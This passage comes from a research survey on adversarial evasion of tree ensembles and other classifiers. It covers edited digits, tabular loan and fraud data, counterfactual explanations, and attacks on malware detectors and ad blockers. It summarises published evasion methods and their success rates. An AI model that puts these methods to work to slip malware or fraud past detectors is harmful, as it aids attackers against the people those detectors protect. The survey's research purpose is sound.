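They then gave the edited images to models trained to resist attacks. One model came with a proof that, for 87% of test images, it would keep the original label under any edit within an L-infinity budget of 0.4. It agreed with the human labelers on 60% of the automated edits and 12% of the edits made by hand, which is about chance level for ten digits. The proof was correct, but the model was wrong when it kept the original label after an edit had changed the digit.

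The predictions of more robust models differed from people's judgments more often. Even models robust only to edits below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these attacks than undefended models.

The same reasoning applies to tree ensembles, although this experiment did not use them. The exact program and Veritas also prove only that a prediction stays constant. A tree ensemble gives one output throughout each box, so if the true boundary cuts through a box, the ensemble is wrong about part of it. Proving that the prediction is constant cannot reveal this error.

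The results also apply to the L-infinity budget of 0.3 that Cascioli and colleagues allowed on digits. At that budget, edits designed to change the label people give an image can do so in roughly a quarter of cases. Most edits found by attacks on tree ensembles probably don't change that label, because the attacks aren't designed to produce a new digit.

### What class separation can prove

An accurate model need not be fragile near its decision boundary if the classes lie far enough apart. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues, who also developed the region-based attack, examined this condition in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). If any two examples with different labels are more than twice the perturbation budget apart, a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust on all of them.

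The proof uses only the triangle inequality. Let r be the budget, x an example, and z any example of another class, with z more than 2r away from x. An edit moves x to a point x′ at most r away. The distance from x′ to z must be greater than 2r − r = r, so x′ is still closer to x than to z. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest example therefore still labels x′ correctly. For example, with a minus at 3, a plus at 6 and a budget of 1, edits can move the minus only as far as 4 and the plus only as far as 5, so a threshold of 4.5 classifies both correctly.

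Tree ensembles can meet this standard too. Under L-infinity distance, the allowed edits of each example fill a box. If the boxes around differently labeled examples don't overlap, a large enough tree can separate them. Prediction flips within the budget are then avoidable, and they occur because the training method failed to find a model that prevents them.

However, the condition concerns only the examples in the dataset, and edits can produce images outside it. It relies on each example's label applying to everything within r, which the experiment with human labelers contradicts for digits. In Goodfellow's comparison without the 1s, the closest digits of different classes were 0.76 apart by L-infinity, so the condition would allow any budget below 0.38. Yet with a budget of 0.3, people changed their label for 21% to 26% of the edits designed to fool them. A model that was perfectly robust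 up to 0.3 would keep the original labels for those images and be wrong.

Separation also doesn't guarantee that a model will classify new examples correctly. A nearest-example classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust on its training examples and still misclassify many new ones.

Suggala and colleagues state a stronger condition. The best possible decision rule, which gives each input its most probable label, must almost never change the label it assigns within the budget of an input that can occur. This condition covers the whole data distribution. If it holds, a classifier can minimise ordinary error and the usual adversarial risk at once. If it fails and training puts enough weight on robustness, the resulting model will be less accurate than the best rule.

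They checked this on artificial data. The inputs fill two squares with a gap of 2 between them, so the best boundary, halfway across, is 1 away from each. Labels are random. One class has a 70% chance in the left square and the other has a 70% chance in the right, so the best possible error rate is 30%. Training for robustness kept the error rate at 30% for L-infinity budgets up to 1, but it could rise for larger budgets.

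In this dataset, examples with different labels lie side by side within each square, so it lacks the separation that Yang and colleagues require. The stronger condition still holds because the best rule makes the same prediction throughout each square. Separation between labeled examples is therefore not necessary for a robust best rule, nor is it enough to determine the true labels around those examples.

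Checking the stronger condition on real data requires knowing the true labels of nearby inputs. Suggala and colleagues cited user studies suggesting that the condition fails for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, at L-infinity budgets larger than those commonly used. They considered it an open question whether the condition holds at the usual budgets.

### The edited 2s and 6s

The edited 6s that Kantchelian and colleagues printed are a fair test of the objection that the edits changed the digit itself. If those images had really become 2s, the ensembles that classified them as 2s would have been correct.

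Under L2 and L-infinity distance, the edits are so small that they are very unlikely to change the digit's meaning. Zhang and colleagues' exact L2 minima for this pair averaged 0.183 for boosted trees and 0.194 for random forests. The closest digits of different classes in Goodfellow's comparison are 2.83 apart, about fifteen times as far. The average L-infinity edit for boosted trees was 0.065, or about 17 of 256 grey levels per pixel, which is too little to erase the loop of a 6. Edits designed to change human labels succeeded only about a quarter of the time, even with an L-infinity budget more than four times as large.

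L0 edits need more caution because each changed pixel can go all the way from black to white. Kantchelian and colleagues considered a limit of 28 changed pixels safe. That may hold for 2s and 6s, but it doesn't hold for digits in general, since changing 20 pixels was enough to turn a 3 into a 5. Judging whether an L0 edit changed the digit therefore requires looking at the printed images.

The objection is stronger for a simpler model, the linear classifier that Tanay and Griffin trained to tell 3s from 7s with an error rate of 2.7%. To make it misclassify 99% of the test digits, they needed edits with an L2 size of 4.6, which is larger than the distance between some real digits of different classes. The edits were easy to see and resembled the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. Tanay and Griffin asked whether such images are adversarial at all. Their figure is about 25 times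 the 0.183 for trees. The two aren't directly comparable, because 4.6 is enough for nearly every digit while 0.183 is an average minimum for another pair of digits, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The objection therefore fails for small L2 and L-infinity edits on this task. The ensembles are oversensitive, and their boundaries are in the wrong place. This conclusion applies to tiny edits on a task with clear classes, and it doesn't extend to every changed prediction within a larger perturbation budget.

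### What a confirmed error means

Even when the true label clearly stays the same, researchers disagree about what the error reveals. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that models learn patterns that do predict the class but that small edits can easily change. They edited images slightly so that a neural network assigned them to another class, then labeled each image with that wrong class. The resulting dataset looked mislabeled to a person, but a new network trained on it classified unedited test images well. The edits must therefore have contained patterns that help predict classes in ordinary data.

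On this view, the model has learned something true about the data, and calling its boundary simply wrong ignores why training put it there. The best reply is that some fragile patterns are useless. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white task with pure noise. A classifier that tolerated some training errors stayed close to the ideal boundary. When they forced a classifier to fit every training image, it did so by tilting its boundary along directions in which the data hardly vary, and tiny, meaningless edits could then fool it. On the 3s and 7s, fitting the training data this closely also increased the test error. In their account, some fragility accompanies a gain in accuracy and some comes only from overfitting.

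A pattern can predict the labels in a dataset without determining what an image shows, so success on the usual test set doesn't show which patterns a model should rely on. Tramèr and colleagues found "overly robust" patterns that predict the labels in a standard dataset and survive large edits, but fail on images whose digit has changed.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner discussed the same findings in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020) and suggested that the patterns might be artefacts, produced by the interaction between the data and the way a network processes them. An artefact can still carry information. A lens flare, for example, isn't an object in the photographed scene, but it can show where the sun was. Ignoring every pattern that people don't recognise might therefore discard real knowledge, but using such patterns without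 understanding them risks serious mistakes.

However, the information a pattern carries depends on how the pattern arose. If someone paints a flare onto a photograph, the flare gives no information about the sun. An attacker likewise adds a pattern without its usual cause. Buckner's argument is a reason to study the patterns before removing them, but it doesn't make the prediction on the edited input correct. His discussion also concerns deep networks, and it is an open question whether the thresholds of a tree ensemble produce comparable artefacts.

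Justin Gilmer and colleagues raised a different doubt in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They argued that an error becomes a security problem only if a realistic attacker would exploit it, and that few realistic attackers have to start from a given input and stay within a small distance of it. Goodfellow makes a similar argument in his lecture, where he calls attacks within a fixed distance a "toy game" for basic research and points out that an attacker can search for one ordinary input that the model misclassifies and send it repeatedly. An attacker who only wanted wrong answers from the random forest in the digit experiment could resubmit one of the four test images it misclassified, without editing it.

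Kantchelian and colleagues gave two reasons to care about small edits. First, some attackers, such as spammers, want the smallest change that gets their content past a filter. Second, a small edit that causes an error is evidence that the model generalises poorly, whether or not anyone would use that edit. The second reason applies even to handwritten digits, where no one stands to gain from the error.

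It is less clear how much a small-edit test can tell us about other errors. Goodfellow had hoped that methods that did well on the test would also do well on inputs that are harder to label, but by 2018 he considered the results disappointing. The best results came from training directly for the test, and the defences did not carry over to edits outside the chosen distance.

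## What counts as a small or harmless change to a row of data?

Nobody can tell just by looking at an edited row whether its true label has stayed the same. Cascioli and colleagues describe a bank's model that changes its loan decision when someone adds one month to the applicant's time in their job. The extra month seems harmless because of what we know about jobs and loans, and no distance formula contains that knowledge.

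### Where image distances fail

The pixels in an image share one unit and range, so an L-infinity budget means the same thing for each. Columns of tabular data differ in both. Suppose a loan applicant is 40, earns 29,999 a year, made one late payment last year and owns no car. The table shows how far an attacker could move each value with a budget of 5 in the original units, and with a budget of 0.1 after rescaling every column to run from 0 to 1.

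| Column | Range in the data | Budget of 5, original units | Budget of 0.1, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 to 500,000 | 29,994 to 30,004 | 0 to 79,999 |
| Age | 18 to 78 | 35 to 45 | 34 to 46 |
| Late payments | 0 to 10 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 2 |
| Owns a car | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

In the original units, the budget allows only a trivial change to income but an absurdly large one to late payments. After rescaling, the attacker can more than double the income but can't change car ownership from no to yes. The range of a column then determines how much the attacker can change it, and that range has no fixed connection with how much a change matters for repayment.

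Categories cause a different problem, because L-infinity distance treats every change of category as equally large. If a table has a yes-or-no column for each job, turning a nurse into a teacher or a pilot switches one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which is a distance of 1 in both cases. A budget below 1 therefore rules out every real change of job, but it may still allow values that no real row could have. If a tree tests whether the nurse column is below 0.5, an attacker can change the tree's answer by lowering that column from 1 to 0.49.

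Loan applicants can't change some attributes, such as their age, so a sensible search for adversarial examples leaves these fixed. The pruning method of Cascioli and colleagues can do this. For a 55-year-old applicant, it deletes every branch for people under 50.

Columns can also depend on one another. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give an example from credit data. The monthly instalment I follows from the size of the loan L, the interest rate per month R and the number of months T:

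I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of about 332. Lowering only the instalment to 300 is a small edit by any of the usual distance measures, but no loan has that combination of terms.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, doubt that "imperceptible" is the right requirement for tabular data. They imagine a fraud detector that uses the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. It is unclear whether anyone would notice a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone. A change from $200 to $2,000 is easy to notice, but a fraudster who gets it past the detector makes a larger profit.

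### Edits that an expert would overlook

One response is to keep imperceptibility but tie it to what a human checker looks at. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019), Ballet, Renard and colleagues consider an applicant who lies on a loan form that a bank employee may read. The employee will study the income and hardly glance at the number of pets, so a lie about pets is safer. They measure how noticeable an edit is with a weighted distance:

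d_v(r) = ‖r ⊙ v‖_p²

Here r lists the change to each feature, v lists the features' importance, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The outer bars denote an ordinary distance such as L1 or L2. If income has importance 0.9 and pets 0.1, raising the rescaled income by 0.1 counts as 0.09, while raising the rescaled number of pets by 0.5 counts as 0.05 (before the squaring in L2). Ballet and colleagues measured each feature's importance by the strength of its correlation with the label.

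Their attack changed between 86% and 97% of predictions on four credit datasets. Its edits were on average 1.7 times as large by L2 distance as those of DeepFool, a standard image attack, but smaller by the weighted distance on every dataset. The models were neural networks. The attack follows gradients, so it can't run on trees, but Kantchelian's exact program accepts a weight for each feature and could minimise a weighted L1 distance for a tree ensemble. The experiment also avoided many of the difficulties of tabular data, since it dropped unordered categories and treated whole-number features as continuous.

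The weighting may also help us tell whether a change alters the true label. The number of pets has little bearing on repayment, so a loan decision that changes with it is probably an error, and more likely to be one than a decision that changes with income. Correlation is a rough guide to a feature's relevance, because a feature may matter only when combined with others.

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) proposes seven properties of an imperceptible edit. In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) measure four of them on eleven datasets: proximity, sparsity, deviation and sensitivity. These favour edits that stay near the original row, alter few features and fit the statistical pattern of the data. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) shows why statistical fit needs separate attention. A standard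 gradient attack on a census dataset produced edits that visibly departed from the pattern of the original rows, because it limited only the size of the change and ignored correlations and categories.

But an edited row can fit the pattern of the data and still have a different true label from the original. An applicant who earns 60,000 is ordinary, and may be a much better risk than one who earns 29,999. A search that pushes edited rows towards ordinary ones can easily push them towards ordinary members of the other class. Measures of how well a row fits the pattern estimate whether anyone would notice the attack, not whether the model's new answer is wrong.

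A tool called AURORA, which Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, keeps implausible rows in its robustness score but gives them less weight. They tried it on a CatBoost model that detects network intrusions. An edited row counts in full up to this distance from the original:

Threshold = 2C + Σ |median(X_j)|

C is the number of categorical features, and the sum runs over the numerical ones. Beyond the threshold, the weight falls linearly, reaches a tenth at twice the threshold and keeps shrinking. The threshold is very generous. Changing one category adds 2 to the distance, so a row in which every category has changed but the numerical features have not still gets full weight.

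### Rules that a row must obey

Simonetto and colleagues let the user write the rules of the domain using arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or". Their program turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the rule holds. For an equation, the penalty is the gap between the two sides, so the impossible instalment of 300 has a penalty of about 32 in the original units. The program adds the penalties of two rules joined by "and", and takes the smaller penalty when they are joined by "or".

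Djilani and colleagues later used their genetic search, MoEvA2, on tabular models and in 2025 still considered it the best of its kind. The search starts with copies of the original row, which already satisfies every rule. In each generation it selects for rows with a low score for the original class, a small L2 distance from the original and a low penalty for breaking the rules.

Simonetto and colleagues attacked a random forest on each of four datasets. For comparison, they ran an extended version of the tree walk by Papernot and colleagues, which doesn't account for the rules. The table gives the percentage of rows whose prediction each attack changed, first with the rules ignored and then with them enforced.

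| Data | Walk, rules ignored | Walk, rules enforced | MoEvA2, rules ignored | MoEvA2, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 11.86 | 0 | 61.84 | 41.51 |
| Botnet traffic | 13.02 | 0 | 7.62 | 5.41 |
| Malware files | 51.99 | 0 | 100 | 39.30 |
| Phishing addresses | 11.25 | 8.50 | 32.06 | 31.89 |

Most of the walk's successes were rows that could not exist, so counting them would have overstated the weakness of the forests. But the forests were still vulnerable to edits that obeyed the rules. MoEvA2 changed about two in five loan decisions without changing the 19 of 47 features that the lender controls. Because it is a heuristic search, it may have missed other edits that work.

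An attack needs to follow the validity rules during its search, because repairing the rows afterward can undo the attack. On a neural network for the botnet data, a standard gradient attack changed every prediction but never produced a valid row. A solver then moved each edited row to the nearest valid one, and the network classified all of the repaired rows correctly.

The same search with the same budget succeeded on 97.48% of loans against a neural network that ranked applicants about as well as the forest did. The forest may have seemed more robust only because the search had less information to work with, since MoEvA2 uses the model's score to guide its search and a forest's score doesn't change under many small edits.

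*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) defines an attack as the smallest L2 edit that changes the label and satisfies every such rule. Research on the gradient-free attacks that trees require has moved more slowly. The survey *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review* (2025) found that only a few gradient-free attacks borrowed from image research had gained feasibility constraints, while gradient attacks usually had them. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) adapts a label-only attack to tables that mix numbers and categories and tests it on tree-based models, among others.

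### What an edit costs and what it earns

Kireev and colleagues replace distance with money. An attacker who turns the row x into x* pays a cost c and, if the attack works, receives a gain g. The difference is the utility:

u(x*) = g(x*) − c(x, x*)

The cost of an edit is the sum of the costs of changing each feature. Each feature's cost function can take any form, and raising a value may cost more than lowering it. The researchers consider any feasible edit that achieves the attacker's goal within the budget a threat, even if it changes the true label.

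In one study of a home-loan dataset, each change has an assumed price. A new email address or a different weekday for the appointment costs $0.10, a SIM card costs $10, and each extra dollar of income costs $1. Transferring a car into the applicant's name for the application period costs $100, and a fake university diploma costs $1,000.

Two changes to a credit score can cost the same even when one is much larger. Some people pay a "donor" with a good credit history to share an account with them, a practice called piggybacking. Kireev and colleagues assume that each deal costs $10,000 and moves the buyer's score halfway to the maximum of 1, so going from x to x′ takes log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x′)) deals. Under this assumption, one deal raises a score from 0.5 to 0.75 or from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large.

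The researchers attacked a logistic regression, a boosted tree ensemble and TabNet, a neural network for tables. On data about automated Twitter accounts, an attack with no spending limit made the models misclassify an average of 87% of the accounts they had originally classified correctly. When the attack also had to gain more than it cost, the figure fell to 22%. This second figure depends on how accounts are valued, and the researchers in effect valued each one at a dollar per follower.

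Their results on card payments are better evidence of genuine errors. The attacker could change the type of device for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of card for $20. With a budget of $10, the attacker could not change the type of card, so every successful edit changed only the device, the email domain or both. These edits succeeded on 45% of payments, again averaged over the three models. A fraudulent payment is still fraudulent when the thief registers a new email address, because the true label depends on who made the payment, so a prediction of "legitimate" is an error.

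The home-loan results are harder to interpret. Kireev and colleagues count the whole loan as the attacker's gain, so average profits were $400,000 to $600,000 per attack. That is reasonable for a fraudster who disappears with the money, but an applicant who repays the loan gains much less, and the lender loses nothing. Utility can show whether an attack is worth making, but not whether the approval was a mistake, since an edit can be profitable either way.

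### One more unit of income

The model refuses a loan to the applicant who earns 29,999, but it would approve the same person with an income of 30,000. An attack program would report this as an edit of one unit. What we can conclude from the edit depends on how the number changed.

Suppose first that the applicant really gets a raise of one unit. If the lender earns 100 on each repaid loan and loses 900 on each default, lending is profitable when the chance of repayment is above 90%. If the raise moves that chance from 89.999% to 90.001%, the lender's policy makes it right to reject the applicant before the raise and approve them after it. Every yes-or-no policy treats some pair of nearly identical people differently. Anyone who thinks this is unfair is objecting to the policy, which could instead vary the interest rate or send close cases to a human. The model is at fault if its estimate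 jumps from, say, 70% to 95%, because one unit of income can't change the risk that much. Tree ensembles can produce such jumps because their scores move in steps, but the changed label alone doesn't show whether the estimate jumped or rose slightly.

Now suppose the applicant still earns 29,999 but writes 30,000 on the form. The true label describes the person, so the lie doesn't change it. The model may still be right about people who do earn 30,000. The fault lies in the data check, and a payslip would expose the lie. A lie of one unit hardly matters, because an honest applicant who earns 30,000 is almost the same risk. But if the applicant had written 60,000, the lender could lose a great deal even though the model's decision boundary had no flaw.

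In the third case, the recorded income rises and is accurate, but the applicant is no better able to repay. For example, a relative might put the applicant on the payroll of a family firm and quietly take the wages back. The payslip is real, so checking the data would not reveal a problem. If the applicant would default either way, the approval is an error of oversensitivity, and the model is at fault because it relies on a number that people can raise without becoming safer borrowers. The borrowed car in Kireev and colleagues' price list is another example. Such a model may have been accurate on past applicants because few of them had changed their finances to win its approval.

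The model can receive the same row in all three cases, so no distance, validity rule or price computed from that row alone can tell them apart.

### The same search as advice

A lender can also use the result of the search to tell the applicant, "You would have received the loan with an income of 30,000." Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. It describes a change to the input, usually the smallest, that would have altered the decision. Finding the smallest such change is the same problem as optimal evasion.

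Gabriele Tolomei and colleagues built such a method for tree ensembles in *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking* (2017). For each path in each tree that ends in the desired label, it adjusts the input just enough to follow that path. It then runs the adjusted inputs through the whole ensemble and keeps the one with the smallest change that alters the overall decision. For the toy ensemble at (3, 3), reaching Tree 1's positive leaf requires raising a to 4, and reaching Tree 3's requires raising b to 5. Either change flips the sum's sign, and the first is smaller by L1 distance. Because each candidate comes from a single tree, the method can miss a smaller change that works through several trees at once. Tolomei and colleagues used it to suggest how advertisers could improve online advertisements that a model had rated as poor.

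In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021), Axel Parmentier and Thibaut Vidal use a mixed-integer program to find the exact optimal counterfactual, as Kantchelian and colleagues had done for attacks. They add constraints on which features a person can act on and use an isolation forest, a tree ensemble that detects outliers, to keep the suggested row plausible. The constraint that age can't fall is as useful for generating attacks as it is for advising people.

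Two papers examine how counterfactual explanations, which serve as advice, differ from adversarial examples, which serve as attacks. Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues, in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2022), compared well-known algorithms for generating each. They derived limits on how far apart the algorithms' outputs can be and found conditions under which the outputs coincide. Timo Freiesleben, in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2022), compared the concepts. He argued that they differ in how much distance from the original each tolerates and in their relation to the true label, since an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual explanation need not be.

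These positions are compatible. Two programs can return the same row, but whether that row is an adversarial example still depends on its true label. A row can also be both an explanation and an adversarial example. If a model rejects an applicant but would approve the same applicant with a work phone listed, telling the applicant so is an honest explanation of the decision and also exposes a probable error.

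### Gaming and improvement

Strategic classification is the study of people who change their features in response to a decision rule, as a loan applicant might after receiving advice. Kireev and colleagues note that researchers in this field do not regard these people as adversaries and usually assume that they gain a fixed amount from a favourable decision, whatever the size of the loan.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019), distinguish between people who respond to a rule by improving and those who respond by gaming it. A student can raise a grade by studying or by cheating, and the teacher sees only the grade. In their model, people divide their effort among activities, each of which raises some of the visible features, and the person who sets the rule wants them to choose activities that bring real improvement.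 Whether any rule can achieve this depends on how each activity affects the features. If cheating raises the homework mark as much as studying does for the same effort but doesn't affect the exam mark, giving the exam more weight can make studying the better choice.

A loan applicant can change their row of data by paying off a debt or by borrowing a car. The lender has to know which changes make repayment more likely, and past data may not show this. Suppose that 90% of applicants with at least 1,000 in savings repay, compared with 70% of the rest. Savings may help people make payments in a bad month, or careful people may both save and repay, with the money itself making no difference. The rows would be the same in either case, so training could produce exactly the same trees.

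Suppose an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying puts aside 1,000 to get the loan. If savings help people repay, the chance rises towards 90%, and a more favourable prediction is right. If careful habits explain why savers repay more often, the chance stays at 70% and the applicant has gamed the model, even without doing anything dishonest. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020), John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt call a change improvement if it alters the outcome through its causes, and gaming if it alters only the features. They proved that designing a rule that rewards improvement requires solving a non-trivial causal inference problem.

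The lender needs the same knowledge to tell whether a changed prediction on an edited row is a correct update or an error. It could get this knowledge by giving 1,000 each to a random half of a group of applicants with no savings, lending to all of them, and comparing how many in each half repay.

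## Do attacks still work when the edited object must keep its function?

Malware is a cleaner test of genuine error than loans or card payments, provided that someone actually runs the edited files. A security researcher can often find out within minutes whether an edited file still does harm by running it on an isolated machine, whereas a lender may wait years to learn whether an applicant repays. If edited ransomware still encrypts a victim's disk, it is still ransomware, however much its feature values have changed, and a detector that flagged the original but passes the edited file is wrong. If the edit broke the program so that it can no longer do damage, "harmless" may be the right answer.

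### From a row of features to a working file

A malware detector of this kind first computes a row of numbers from the file, such as its size, the number of outside functions it uses, and how often each byte value occurs. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury et al., 2019) calls the set of possible rows the feature space and the set of real objects the problem space. A function φ turns an object z into its row, x = φ(z).

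The exact methods for tree ensembles work in feature space and return an edited row. The attacker must then find a file that produces this row, and there is usually no formula for inverting φ. Many files can produce the same row, and some rows match no file. Changing the file also tends to alter features the attacker meant to leave alone, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. For example, adding text to a file to raise its count of readable strings also increases its size.

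The toy ensemble shows how a small edit in feature space can be impossible to make on the real object. From (3, 3), raising a to 4 flips the prediction to "plus". Suppose the only possible change to the real object raises a by 3 each time. The first change gives a = 6, where the sum is −0.8 and the prediction is still "minus", and repeating the change doesn't flip it.

An attacker in problem space therefore searches for a sequence of changes T to the object itself, such that

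g(φ(T(z))) = t

where g is the classifier and t is the label the attacker wants. Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions that such an attack should state and meet:

- Available changes: the attacker uses only changes that can be made to the real object automatically. In software, this often means adding content but not removing any.
- Preserved function: the edited object still does what the attacker needs. No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so the definition relies on a set of tests, and two objects count as equivalent if they pass all of them.
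- Plausibility: the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Checking this usually takes human judges.
- Resistance to preprocessing: the edit survives steps that involve no machine learning, such as a filter that strips unused code.

Only preserved function directly affects the true label. If edited malware still works, it is still malware even if it looks odd to an analyst, and a detector that classifies it as benign is wrong. The other conditions determine whether anyone could carry out the attack.

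Pierazzi and colleagues found that earlier attacks on malware detectors often failed one of the conditions. One attack on Android apps added entries to the file that lists an app's permissions. The apps kept working, but a simple check for unused permissions would have removed the additions. Another attack may have changed what the apps did, which could explain why many of them failed. Pierazzi and colleagues then built an attack to meet all four conditions and tested it on a dataset of about 170,000 Android apps. It evaded a well-known detector and a hardened version of that detector, taking a few minutes per app. Both detectors are linear models, so the result shows that realistic attacks are possible but doesn't measure how trees respond to them.

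### Attacks on malware detectors

Attacks on forests have had their highest success rate against PDFrate, a random forest that detects malicious PDFs. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked its public online version and lowered its scores considerably. They relied on the design of their edits to keep the documents working.

In 2016, Weilin Xu, Yanjun Qi and David Evans went further and tested whether the edited documents still worked. They edited 500 malicious PDFs using a genetic search guided by the detector's score, and compared each edited document's behaviour with the original's in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a file does. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) reports that the search produced nearly 17,000 evasive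 variants and succeeded for all 500 starting files, against both PDFrate and a second detector. The experiment used a research reimplementation of PDFrate. A later attack by Hung Dang and colleagues used only the yes-or-no outputs of PDF detectors, also checked behaviour, and succeeded on every test file.

Anderson and colleagues attacked a boosted tree ensemble that they had trained on 100,000 Windows programs. At the threshold they chose, it caught about 90% of malware and wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless files. The attacker was a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. It received only the detector's label and could make at most ten changes per file. They trained one agent on each of four malware collections and tested it on 200 files it had not seen, leaving out any that the detector already missed.

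| Malware collection | Evasion by trained agent | Evasion by random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed malware | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a virus family) | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

The agent did barely better than random choice. An attacker could therefore get most of these results without learning anything about the model.

Anderson and colleagues chose changes that they expected to preserve a program's function, so they did not run every file. When they later checked ten evasive files from the mixed collection, only eight ran properly. If that share held throughout, the 24% evasion rate would fall to about 19%. Ten files are too few for a good estimate, and the true share of working files could plausibly be anywhere from under half to nearly all. A broken file that passes the detector isn't a detection error, so the published rates overstate the number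 of errors by an unknown amount.

The same doubt affects their results on commercial products, because some of the edited files may no longer have worked. They uploaded the files to VirusTotal, which scans each file with dozens of antivirus engines. For the mixed collection, the median number of engines that flagged a file fell from 54 of 65 to 26 after the agent's edits, and to 16 after random edits. But VirusTotal doesn't run the full protection that antivirus companies sell, and its engines combine many techniques, so the drop can't be attributed to tree ensembles.

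Two of the researchers later helped to create EMBER, a public dataset of Windows file features released with a boosted-tree detector built in LightGBM. *MERLIN* (2022) reports that reinforcement learning evaded this detector 67% of the time with one algorithm and 74.2% with another. Against a commercial antivirus product, the rates were 30% and 70%. These rates count changed predictions, which are genuine errors only when the edited files still work.

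EMBER's detector has also appeared in public contests where participants try to get malware past machine-learning models. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, say that such contests attracted many security practitioners but much of the resulting work remains unpublished.

For Windows malware, the best test of attacks on a forest that checks whether the edited files still work comes from Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They trained a random forest of 100 trees and attacked it with AIMED, a genetic search by Raphael Castro and colleagues. AIMED makes the same kinds of changes that Anderson and colleagues used, but it sends the edited files to a sandbox and keeps only those that still work. Of 1,069 malicious files that the forest had detected, the attack got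 about 254 (23.75%) past it.

This is close to Anderson and colleagues' highest rate and far below the 100% for PDFs. The PDF attack by Xu and colleagues could use the detector's score, but Dang and colleagues succeeded without it, so access to the score can't fully explain the gap. The limit of about ten changes per Windows file probably contributes, and differences in file format and in the detectors' features may too.

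### Ad blockers and botnet detectors

An advertisement remains an advertisement if the browser still fetches and displays it, so ad blocking also offers a fairly clear true label. *AdGraph* (Iqbal, Snyder and colleagues, 2018) describes an ad blocker built into a modified version of the Chromium browser. It records in a graph how a page's elements, scripts and network requests depend on one another, computes features from the graph, and uses a random forest to decide which requests to block. Its decisions agreed with human-written filter lists 95.33% of the time.

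Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Eluding ML-based Adblockers With Actionable Adversarial Examples*, designed an attack called A4 to deal with side effects. It works in a loop:

1. Compute a promising edit from a neural network that imitates the forest.
2. Adjust the edit so that every feature keeps a valid value.
3. Make the corresponding changes to the web page.
4. Compute the features again from the changed page, including any that moved as a side effect.
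5. Ask the forest for its label, and repeat if it still says "ad".

An earlier version of this work, *A4* (2020), gives detailed results for a forest retrained on the researchers' own crawl of popular websites. Of the 1,430 ad requests they tried to disguise, 857 (59.93%) got through. When they ran the loop only once, 32.52% got through. An ordinary gradient attack that ignored the constraints produced no usable pages. The 2021 version can alter 19 features instead of 7 and reports a success rate of about 81%.

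The researchers did not confirm with real ad servers that every disguised request still delivered its advertisement. They wrote rules meant to ensure this, such as only adding page elements, and assumed that advertisers would adjust their servers to accept rewritten addresses. Delivery depends heavily on that assumption, because successful edits in the 2020 version lengthened the web address by an average of about 21,000 characters, and common web servers by default reject addresses longer than about 8,000. A blocker could also catch such addresses with a simple length check, so the edits seem to have little resistance to preprocessing.

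A much simpler attack randomly changes the domain names and query strings of ad and tracker addresses, without using a model or a search. Siby, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *WebGraph*, tested it on a version of AdGraph they rebuilt with a tree-based classifier. It fooled the classifier for 8.72% of 691,602 altered addresses. The rate rose to 96.62% when the website cooperated by letting the tracker use one of the website's subdomains.

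The three features that most influenced the classifier's decisions were the length of the address, whether it was a subdomain of the site being visited, and whether it belonged to a third party. A tracker can change all three and keep tracking. Siby and colleagues replaced these features with ones that describe what a script does, such as storing an identifier in the browser or passing it to another company. Accuracy stayed comparable, while the attacker's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about 8%. Much of the weakness therefore came from the choice of features, and a different kind of model trained on the same features might have had the same weakness.

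There is less evidence on botnet detectors, which search records of network connections for traffic from networks of hijacked computers. In *Evading Botnet Detectors Based on Flows and Random Forest with Adversarial Samples* (2018), Giovanni Apruzzese and Michele Colajanni found that random forest detectors were easy to evade with slight changes to the recorded traffic. They did not have a working botnet send the altered traffic. In 2022, Dyrmishi and colleagues still knew of no attack on botnet detectors that worked in problem space.

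The table sets out what researchers attacked and how they knew that the object still worked.

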